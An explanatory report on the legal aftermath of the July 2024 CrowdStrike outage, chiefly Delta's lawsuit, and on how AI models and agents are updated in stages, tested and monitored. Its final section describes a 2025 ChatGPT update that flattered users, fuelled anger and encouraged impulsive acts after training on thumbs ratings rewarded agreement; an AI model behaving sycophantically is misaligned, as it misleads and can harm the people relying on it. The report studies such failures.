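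The government also has some influence as a buyer. Federal software suppliers must confirm on a standard form that they follow secure development practices. The January order would have required checks of suppliers' evidence and publication of the results, but the June order removed the requirement to submit the forms for those checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump's Cyber Mandate*. Even strict checks of the forms would mainly have covered how a company develops software, and CrowdStrike's sensor had already passed its usual development tests.

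### What drove the changes instead

CrowdStrike promised staged release for content two days after it received the committee's letter, so political attention may have sped up the promise. But the main reforms were finished by the time Meyers testified, and the official guidance came a month after his testimony.

Customers probably had more influence. CrowdStrike led the endpoint security market with a share of only 17.7%, according to Swalwell, so customers who lost confidence in it could choose from many other companies. A second, similar outage could have cost CrowdStrike far more in lost business than it would save by skipping a canary release.

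Representative William Timmons told Meyers that the outage probably would not happen again, mainly because of damages, and asked how CrowdStrike would make its victims whole. Meyers talked about getting customers back online and rebuilding trust, but did not commit to paying them. The threat of lawsuits may well have encouraged quick repairs, though no court had yet decided what CrowdStrike owed.

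The closest thing to a binding rule for other vendors is Microsoft's requirement that its antivirus partners release updates gradually. Microsoft can relax that requirement at any time, and CrowdStrike can shorten the waits between its rollout stages without telling anyone. Customers harmed by a careless release would then have to rely on their contracts and the courts.

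## Delta's lawsuit and the question of gross negligence

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days after the outage and estimates its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta limits any payment to less than $10 million. To recover more, Delta has to prove something worse than an ordinary mistake. Its main evidence is that CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to all its Windows customers at once, without first loading it on any test machine. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go forward, but no court has yet decided whether releasing the update this way was grossly negligent.

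### Two suits on the same day

Within weeks of the outage, Delta's chief executive threatened to sue over lost revenue and extra costs. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike on 25 October 2024 in the Superior Court of Fulton County, Georgia. In its *Complaint* (2024), Delta makes seven claims, including breach of contract and fraud, and also seeks legal fees and punitive damages.

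CrowdStrike sued Delta the same day in a federal court in Georgia. According to the law firm FMG Law, CrowdStrike asked the court to declare that the contract governs the dispute and that CrowdStrike had not committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A week later Delta asked the federal court to dismiss the case as a "transparent attempt" to avoid the state suit (Konnath, 2024, *Delta Rips 'Transparent' CrowdStrike Bid To Duck Liability*). If the contract gives the Fulton County state courts exclusive jurisdiction, as Delta alleges, Delta had a good argument that the case belonged there.

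Only the state case has advanced. In its March 2026 summary of legal proceedings over the outage, CrowdStrike describes Delta's suit but does not mention its own.

### Why Delta took five days to recover

Delta blames the nature of the fault, saying that the update crashed most of its Windows computers, including its backup systems, and that staff had to repair many of them one at a time. The airline said it reset 40,000 servers by hand and that the cancellations and delays affected about 1.3 million customers, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

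CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's "antiquated IT infrastructure" in a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025). TechCentral reported that CrowdStrike also says Delta repeatedly refused help from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. By comparison, American and United were almost back to normal within three days.

Both accounts may be partly right. Delta's backup systems were of little use because the same update crashed them, and an airline can reduce that risk by running its backups on a different operating system. But Delta would not have needed the backups that morning if CrowdStrike had tested the file.

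The dispute over Delta's recovery from the outage mainly affects how much Delta can claim, since American courts usually deduct losses that the victim could reasonably have avoided. If Delta had cancelled only about 1,500 flights, as United did, and its losses had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $107 million. The comparison is crude because the two airlines may have relied on Windows to different degrees. But $107 million is still more than ten times what CrowdStrike says it could owe, so the contract's limit on liability matters more than the dispute over Delta's recovery.

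### What the contract allows Delta to recover

The two companies' main contract, signed in June 2022, caps each side's liability and excludes "consequential damages", meaning losses that follow from a failure rather than the value of the failed service. A refund of Delta's Falcon subscription would cover a direct loss. Hotel rooms for stranded passengers and lost ticket sales would probably be consequential, and such losses presumably make up most of the $500 million. If Delta won only for breach of contract, it might therefore collect less than 2% of what it claims.

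Software companies have a reasonable argument for such caps. A vendor liable for all its customers' losses from an outage like this one would have to charge them far more. But a low cap also gives the vendor less reason to spend money on preventing a disaster.

Delta therefore needs a claim that the cap does not limit. Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to avoid liability for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This is probably why CrowdStrike asked the federal court to declare that it had committed neither.

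Even then, Delta faces a separate obstacle, the economic loss rule. Negligence and trespass are torts, which are wrongs that people can sue over without having a contract. Under the rule, a company that suffers purely financial losses because its supplier performed a contract badly normally has to sue for breach of contract, not for a tort. For example, if payroll software miscalculates a company's wages, the company can sue the supplier under their contract, but it usually can't sue for negligence over the same error to recover more than the contract allows. In December 2024, CrowdStrike relied on this rule when it asked the judge to dismiss Delta's case, NBC Philadelphia reported.

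The rule generally allows claims based on duties that exist whether or not there is a contract. One such duty, which everyone has, is not to tamper with other people's computers, and this is one reason Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass.

### Was it gross negligence?

Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, while gross negligence in Georgia is a failure to take even slight care. Delta describes slight care as the care that "persons of common sense, however inattentive they may be", would take in the same situation. Delta must therefore show that even a rather careless company would have done more than CrowdStrike did.

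Delta's best argument is that the missing precautions would have been easy to take. A single up-to-date test machine would almost certainly have crashed, and the detection arithmetic for staged release shows that a canary of a few machines would have been enough to catch the fault. Staging would also have spared Delta nearly all the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1,000 random machines out of the 8.5 million, about five of them would have been among Delta's 40,000 servers.

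Delta also argues that CrowdStrike knew the danger. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was chief technology officer at McAfee when it released its faulty update in 2010. Delta adds that a CrowdStrike update caused similar trouble on Linux a few months before July 2024, though Delta does not specify whether it was a content update. The most damaging fact is probably that CrowdStrike already released its sensor in stages, so it understood the precaution and had the means to carry it out, but did not apply it to detection content.

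CrowdStrike can reply that it took some care, since the file had passed its validator and earlier rules for the same template had worked. It can also argue, as Meyers did in Congress, that treating content as code was not an industry standard. Delta counters by citing the chief executive of SentinelOne, who said gradual rollouts and customer control were "table stakes". SentinelOne competes with CrowdStrike and had an interest in saying so, but witnesses from other security companies could help settle the disagreement.

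Ordinary negligence looks easy to prove on these facts, but gross negligence is harder because CrowdStrike had several checks and a good record. Still, none of those checks involved running the new file, which would go straight into the kernel of millions of machines. Trying it on one computer is such an obvious step that a jury could reasonably find CrowdStrike grossly negligent for skipping it.

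Delta weakens its case by overstating it. The company calls the update "untested", although CrowdStrike had validated it. It also alleges that CrowdStrike added a 21st field in July and changed that field's rule from a specific pattern to a wildcard. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the field had been in the template since February, and the July file did the reverse, replacing a wildcard with a specific pattern.

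This error matters because the coding mistake was in the sensor, and customers could control when they installed new sensor versions. CrowdStrike can therefore argue that Delta itself accepted the defective code. That argument does not excuse the failure to test the July file, but it undermines Delta's portrayal of CrowdStrike as having secretly rewritten a sound driver.

After the outage, CrowdStrike wrote that new rules should be released in stages, and Delta also quotes this as an admission that CrowdStrike should have released them that way before. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. Delta may have more success with what CrowdStrike disclosed about the methods it used before 19 July, such as testing only the first rule for each template inside a working sensor.

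### Was it trespass?

Delta says it had turned off automatic updates in Falcon so it could test changes before they reached its computers, and that CrowdStrike sent the July file anyway. If that setting denied CrowdStrike permission to install the file, and CrowdStrike knew this, the update might count as computer trespass under Georgia law. This claim would be valuable to Delta, which is seeking lost profits as well as its expenses under the trespass statute.

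Much depends on what the setting covered. Delta had probably refused only automatic sensor updates, since customers could not refuse Rapid Response Content at the time. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike says the contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems.

Delta's experience also weakens its case. The contract had been in force for 750 days before the outage. At 10 to 12 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have released 7,500 to 9,000 content updates in that time, and Delta's machines presumably received most of them.

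Delta alleges in response that CrowdStrike revealed only after the outage that content updates could change how the kernel driver behaved, and that Delta would never have agreed to this. Internal emails and product manuals should show whether Delta's engineers understood the difference between the two kinds of update, and if they did, the trespass claim is weak.

Delta also argues that the channel files were an unauthorised "back door", which CrowdStrike had promised in the contract not to introduce into Delta's computers. This seems a stretch, because the clause is about routines designed to let in unauthorised users or do damage, and customers pay security companies to send new detection rules. It is more plausible that CrowdStrike did not explain clearly enough that customers who turned off updates would still receive one kind.

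### The ruling of 16 May 2025

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe granted only part of CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case. Transportation Today reported that she had dismissed most of the lawsuit, but AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported that most of the claims could proceed.

AirlineGeeks was right, as the list of claims shows:

| Claim | What Delta alleges | After the ruling |
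|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | CrowdStrike did not test the file on a machine or release it in stages | Continues |
| Computer trespass | CrowdStrike installed the file although Delta had turned off automatic updates | Continues |
| Trespass to personal property | The file interfered with Delta's computers | Continues |
| Breach of contract | CrowdStrike did poor work and built a back door | Continues |
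| Fraud | CrowdStrike misled Delta about its methods when selling and renewing Falcon | Continues in part |
| Defective product | Falcon and the update were defective | Withdrawn by Delta before the ruling |
| Deceptive business practices | CrowdStrike advertised certifications that it bypassed | Withdrawn by Delta before the ruling |

Reports of the judge's order disagree mostly about the fraud claim. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that a narrower claim survived, about CrowdStrike's promise that there was no back door. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed the fraud claim, but the words it quotes from the order reject only alleged misrepresentations "prior to June 30, 2022", the date of the contract. Those words fit KSL's account better.

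The ruling is weak evidence of who is right, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they could support a claim. Georgia judges are especially reluctant to dismiss at this stage. Ellerbe referred to these "indulgent standards" when she wrote that Delta's allegations were "sufficient to state a claim for gross negligence". She relied on the allegation that testing the file on one computer would have revealed the error. She did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, or that Delta's setting covered content updates.

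She also cited CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, who accepted an award for "Most Epic Fail" at the Def Con hacking conference in August 2024 and said there that the company had got things "horribly wrong". The remark is weak evidence of gross negligence, since a careful company can make a horrible mistake and admit it. If courts give such remarks much weight, executives will have good reason to apologise less candidly.

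The ruling was better for CrowdStrike on damages. Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive and wrote that one of them "would eviscerate" it. She added that both companies were sophisticated businesses and could have agreed to avoid the rule. The trespass and gross negligence claims presumably survived because they may involve duties independent of the contract.

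Carlinsky said the remaining claims would end in a payment of single-digit millions of dollars at most, and Transportation Today called this likely. That outcome is possible, but it is too early to predict, because if a jury found gross negligence or deliberate trespass, the court would still have to decide whether the cap applied.

### The case since then

The case is now in a division of the court that handles complex business disputes. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, it was still in discovery in March 2026. In discovery, each side has to hand over documents and can question the other's witnesses. There appears to have been no trial or settlement by early December 2026.

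Discovery could answer questions that CrowdStrike left open in its testimony to Congress, such as whether a person had to approve each content update. The public may never see the answers, though, because companies usually keep such documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone presents them at trial.

Transportation Today reported that Delta was still using Falcon in 2025. CrowdStrike's lawyers may ask why an airline would keep software it says contains a dangerous back door. Delta could reply that CrowdStrike has since fixed its release process, and that replacing security software across a large airline is slow and risky.

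### Shareholders, passengers and an insurer

The other lawsuits have ended, or could end, without any decision on whether CrowdStrike should have released the file in stages.

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike in Texas eleven days after the outage, arguing that it had misled them. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026. He ruled that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that executives had a motive to mislead investors or were severely reckless about the truth of their statements, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). The shareholders did not appeal, so the judgment is final. The ruling concerned what CrowdStrike told investors, so it does not rule out that the company was careless with its software.

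Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike in Texas for negligence and public nuisance. They wanted compensation for expenses such as new flights, hotel rooms and missed work, as Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reported. Pitman dismissed the case in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services. The passengers argued that CrowdStrike is not an airline, but Pitman wrote, in a passage quoted by CrowdStrike (2025), that this "does not prevent" the law from applying. The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026. Even if they win, the appeal court would probably only return the case to Pitman, who would then have to consider the negligence claim for the first time.

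Passengers have had more success against Delta. In May 2025 another federal judge, Mark Cohen, allowed a suit to proceed by customers who said Delta had denied them full refunds. The Department of Transportation later closed its investigation of Delta without a penalty, but the refund suit is separate and depends on what Delta owed its passengers, regardless of what caused the cancellations.

A cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes United nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If the insurer is right, at least one large airline has recovered its losses without a public ruling on CrowdStrike's conduct. CrowdStrike says it has made settlement offers to some customers, whom it has not named, and that its own insurance will cover the offers entirely.

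### Does a vendor have a legal duty to release updates in stages?

No American court has yet said so. Ellerbe's order comes closest, because it treats the lack of testing as enough to begin a case for gross negligence, and Delta's complaint also relies on the lack of staging. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and she could still reject the claim after seeing the evidence.

The order still gives software companies reason to worry, because a vendor that skips staged release and causes a large outage can no longer assume that its contract will end a lawsuit quickly. A long case is expensive even for a company that wins. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters over the two financial years to January 2026, after expected insurance payments. That figure covers more than lawsuits, but it is already many times the amount that CrowdStrike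 says it could owe Delta.

The next vendor to cause such an outage would also have a weaker defence than CrowdStrike. Courts often judge negligence partly by what other companies in the industry do. In July 2024 CrowdStrike could plausibly argue that few vendors released detection data in stages. Since then it has adopted the practice, American and Australian agencies have recommended it for all code and configuration changes, and Microsoft has required its antivirus partners to release product updates gradually. A vendor that sent a kernel-level update to all its customers at once in 2026 would find it hard to argue that it had followed normal industry practice.

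Customers can write a duty into their contracts instead of waiting for a court to create one. Delta's contract promised "thorough and workmanlike" service, which leaves plenty of room for argument. A more useful clause would require the vendor to test every update, including data files, on at least one machine running each supported version of Windows, and then release it in stages with a minimum wait between them. It could also set a much higher liability cap for losses caused by an update that skipped these steps. Small customers have little power to demand such terms, but an airline or a large bank probably could.

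## How AI models and agents are updated in stages

AI companies already release some updates in stages. OpenAI tries a new ChatGPT model on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Utah is letting an AI prescribe acne treatment under supervision that loosens as the AI's record grows. But providers can change most parts of an AI system without telling customers, and no law in force appears to require them to release those changes gradually.

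### The parts that change

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. The provider adds a system prompt, a text of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, also needs a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. An update to any of these parts can change what the system does:

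| Part | What an update might do | What customers usually learn | How the provider can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Make the model friendlier, or better at coding | New models get an announcement; smaller changes may not | Switch users back to the old weights |
| System prompt | Tell the model to give shorter answers | Often nothing | Restore the old text |
| Harness and tools | Let an agent run commands or send email | A version number, if the customer installs the software | Restore the old version |
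| Memory | Store more facts about each user | Varies | Restore the old software and remove what the faulty version stored |
| Safety filters | Block more requests, or fewer | Often nothing | Restore the old filter |
| Serving software | Store the weights less precisely to save money | Rarely anything | Restore the old software |
| Routing | Send easy questions to a cheaper model | Usually nothing | Restore the old rule |

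*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI providers disclose. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. Only two of the nine flag changes that affect safety. One person scored the providers using public documents and ordinary access to the models, so a few scores may be wrong, but the gaps are too common for that to matter much.

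In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began a full rollback to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A provider should be able to restore a filter or a routing rule about as fast as a prompt, since these are also small. Memory is harder to clean up, because restoring the old software doesn't remove what the faulty version saved about users.

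The system prompt is the closest counterpart to CrowdStrike's channel files, since it is also data that the provider can send to everyone at once. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A provider that stages new models but not new prompts is doing much the same as CrowdStrike, which staged its software releases but not its channel files.

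### Hosted models and downloaded ones

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it runs ChatGPT on computers it controls. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can publish a corrected version, but they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A downloaded model works without an internet connection, and whoever has a copy can ignore the correction or retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

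This also means that a canary release does almost nothing to limit harm. If a developer gives the file to 1,000 strangers, any of them can pass it on to everyone else. The developer therefore has to find serious faults before publication.

Once a customer downloads a model's weights, nobody else can change them. A hospital that runs such a model on its own servers decides when to update and can keep the old file forever. It loses some of that control if it rents the same model from a hosting company, because the host chooses the serving software. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights, which can affect the model's answers.

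### One lab's release process

In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI described how it prepared new versions of ChatGPT's model:

1. Engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model.
2. They run offline evaluations, which test the candidate on prepared tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation.
3. Experts inside the company spend a lot of time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
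4. The company runs safety evaluations. These mainly cover harm that a malicious user could do with the model, along with sensitive topics such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models, it also tests whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and testers inside and outside the company try to break the safeguards.
5. A small number of users receive the candidate in an A/B test, while the others keep the old model. OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how much they use each model.
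6. If the results look good, the company releases the model to everyone. In April 2025 this took two days.
7. It then monitors usage and feedback.

OpenAI's sequence closely resembles the one CrowdStrike adopted for its content updates, with the A/B test serving as the canary stage. Neither company gives the size or length of its test.

The companies differ most in what they measure. CrowdStrike can count crashed machines, but OpenAI has to judge whether an answer was good, and users may like a bad one. The flattering update did well in the A/B test, and OpenAI released it even though some of its experts felt something was slightly off.

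OpenAI could block a release over poor results on its main safety evaluations, but it used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress. After the April update, it promised to let such behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to try a model early.

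### Staging by share of users

A provider can stage an update with an A/B test, which gives the new model to only a share of users. This is easier for a hosted model than for security software, because customers have nothing to install. During a small test, the old model is still running for everyone else, so the provider can quickly switch the test group back to it. After a full release, the provider may have to free up enough computers to run the old model before switching users back.

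Because even a good model gets some complaints, the provider has to compare rates. Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 5% of rated answers and that a new version raises this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, the provider needs about

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

ratings in each group, where *p* is the average rate and *d* is the difference. With *p* = 0.0525 and *d* = 0.005, that comes to about 32,000 ratings. A popular chatbot could collect them quickly, but a company whose agent handles 200 insurance claims a day could not.

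*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process that the software company FlowX.AI designed for business agents. A changed agent first has to beat the old one on prepared cases by a statistically significant margin. It then handles perhaps 10% of live work, and the system automatically rolls back if its scores fall. The design is sensible, but the paper illustrates it with an imaginary insurer, so it provides no evidence of how well the process works.

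### Staging by who gets access

A company can also choose its early users by how much it trusts them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It gave some research partners early access, and published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

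OpenAI could not take back any of these releases, because it had published the weights. But releasing the smaller versions first let it watch for widespread misuse and withhold the next version if it saw any. By November it had found no strong evidence of such misuse. Outside researchers had already built a comparable model by then, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology out of circulation for much longer.

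In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic did not release the weights, so it could end a user's access.

Restricted access mainly protects against misuse. It is a poor way to find ordinary faults, because trusted experts are not representative of the public. Testing by security engineers, for example, is unlikely to reveal how a model treats a lonely teenager. A lab that opens a restricted model to the public should therefore still begin with a small share of ordinary users.

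### Staging by how much the AI may do alone

Utah stages AI by autonomy. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
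| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To move up a stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Each stage also has a minimum length, like bake time in a software rollout, because a skin reaction may take weeks to appear.

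The samples are small. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that such events affect fewer than 0.6% of patients. That uncertainty seems acceptable for acne, which Nolla chose partly because it is low risk, but it would not be acceptable for a drug that can kill patients.

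Stage 3 would also be slow to reveal a new fault. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten wrong prescriptions. Reports of side effects would help, but a patient who gets a useless cream may never report anything.

Utah has asked for more evidence in another pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the fact, with a threshold of 99%, before monthly sampling begins.

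The state's first such pilot has moved slowly. Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Results from the first five months suggested that the AI generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article also reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

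An AI system is given autonomy based on the record of one version of its software, and an update may make that record obsolete. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla requires the company to follow an approved safety protocol and all parties to sign any amendment. Whether Nolla could replace its model without an amendment depends on how precisely the protocol describes the system.

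*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a provider releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the company using the agent should suspend it until it passes a new round of tests. That makes sense if the provider forces the change, but a company that can stay on the old version could test the new one while the agent keeps running. A prescribing AI could also reasonably return to stage 1 for the first 100 patients after each major update, so that patients could still use the service.

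### Pinning and forced retirement

Companies that build products on someone else's model usually access it through an API, an interface for programs. Many APIs let customers pin a version, as CrowdStrike now does for content. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that customers can pin.

Customers can easily think they have pinned a version when they haven't, because providers also offer aliases, which are names that point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek changed the model behind the name deepseek-chat across ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which version each alias currently points to. Chatbot users have even less information, since none of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses exactly which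 version the chatbot runs.

A pinned version may also change in other ways, because the provider can alter its filters or serving software. Its behavior can also depend on the host. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

Customers can't pin a model version forever, because the provider eventually needs the computers for newer models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. A customer that moved to Amazon could have kept using the model for another 143 days.

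Once the old version is retired, customers can no longer roll back to it. The safest time to try a replacement is therefore well before the retirement date, when they can give the new version a small share of their work and still return to the old one.

### Detecting changes nobody announced

Customers can now check cheaply for unannounced changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of additional training, and checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

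The team tracked 189 API endpoints, each a model at a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with downloadable weights. Hosts of open models may have made up most of the sample, so this doesn't mean that private models change less often. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip. Many of the changes may have made no practical difference to users.

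Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through a large gateway return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two replies, because even a tiny change in the weights can then change how often the model gives each one. It costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind.

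Customers who buy access through a reseller also worry that they may not be getting the model they paid for. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the obscure facts it gets right and the mistakes it consistently repeats. Of 28 endpoints checked on six platforms, 7 did not match the model they were supposed to provide. One check of GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, cost about 67 cents.

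### Testing a new version before adopting it

A company can detect that a model has changed without knowing whether its own product still works. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies write down what they need from a model, such as valid formatting every time and no security violations. Companies would then test each new version separately for each type of risk and hold it back if it misses a threshold.

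In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, newer versions sometimes broke formatting rules that older ones had followed. One model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The team suspected an unannounced change but ran each prompt only three to five times. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, so randomness could also explain the failure.

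Average scores can hide such problems. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of older language models that classify text. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the examples that both versions got right, the share still classified correctly after the researchers added extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. Across three updates, their tool flagged 16 such regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

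Customers' own prompt changes need testing too. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general good-practice rules to the prompts of two small models. On a task that required answers with proper citations, one model's score fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data, so whether this kind of edit helps can depend on the task.

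*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the new version makes a different choice. Suppose that a company replays 1,000 old requests, and the new version declines 20 that the old one answered and answers 20 that the old one declined. The refusal rate is unchanged, but *D* is 4%, and someone can read those 40 cases. *D* does not count requests that both versions answer, even if the new answer is wrong, so the company also needs to test whether answers are correct.

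These trials are small, and some used old or weak models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models get worse. They are still a good reason to test each update on the customer's own tasks. A suite of 100 test cases is inexpensive to run and, if the cases are typical, has a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 3% of requests.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring for general-purpose models. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European rules use terms such as "material" change without clearly defining when an update calls for disclosure or a new evaluation. The main official threshold depends on how much computing power was used to modify a model, so it would not cover a new system prompt or filter. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers: a large change in abilities or refusals, a measurable drift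 in behaviour, and any change to a part such as the prompt, filters or routing. These triggers would lead to disclosure or new tests but not to a staged release.

Utah has come closer with a draft law on clinical AI, published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), hospitals would have to record which version of each AI tool they run. An AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Checking only a sample of decisions, or checking them after the patient has the prescription, would not count as meaningful review, so stages 2 and 3 of the acne pilot would need such an agreement.

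The draft does not appear to require stages as such, but the state could write them into each agreement, as it has done with its pilots, and make the company's permission depend on them. For now, these agreements are the closest thing to a legal duty to release AI in stages, and they cover increases in a system's autonomy more clearly than updates to its model.

The draft would also put more financial pressure on developers than CrowdStrike faces under its contract with Delta, which caps its liability. Patients harmed by an AI that acted before a clinician's review could sue its developer for malpractice and recover their full losses. This would give developers a strong reason to try an update on a few patients first.

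## What three faulty AI rollouts showed

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 pleased the small group of users who tried it first. OpenAI withdrew it within days of the full release because it also fuelled people's anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, server faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and three changes made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. Both times, user complaints did more than Anthropic's automated checks to expose the fault.

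### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers made many versions with slightly different training and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily.

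OpenAI later traced the flattery to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

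OpenAI therefore used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the more agreeable model then scores better in the A/B test. A larger test would not have corrected this bias and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery, but none of the evaluations it required before a release specifically tracked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

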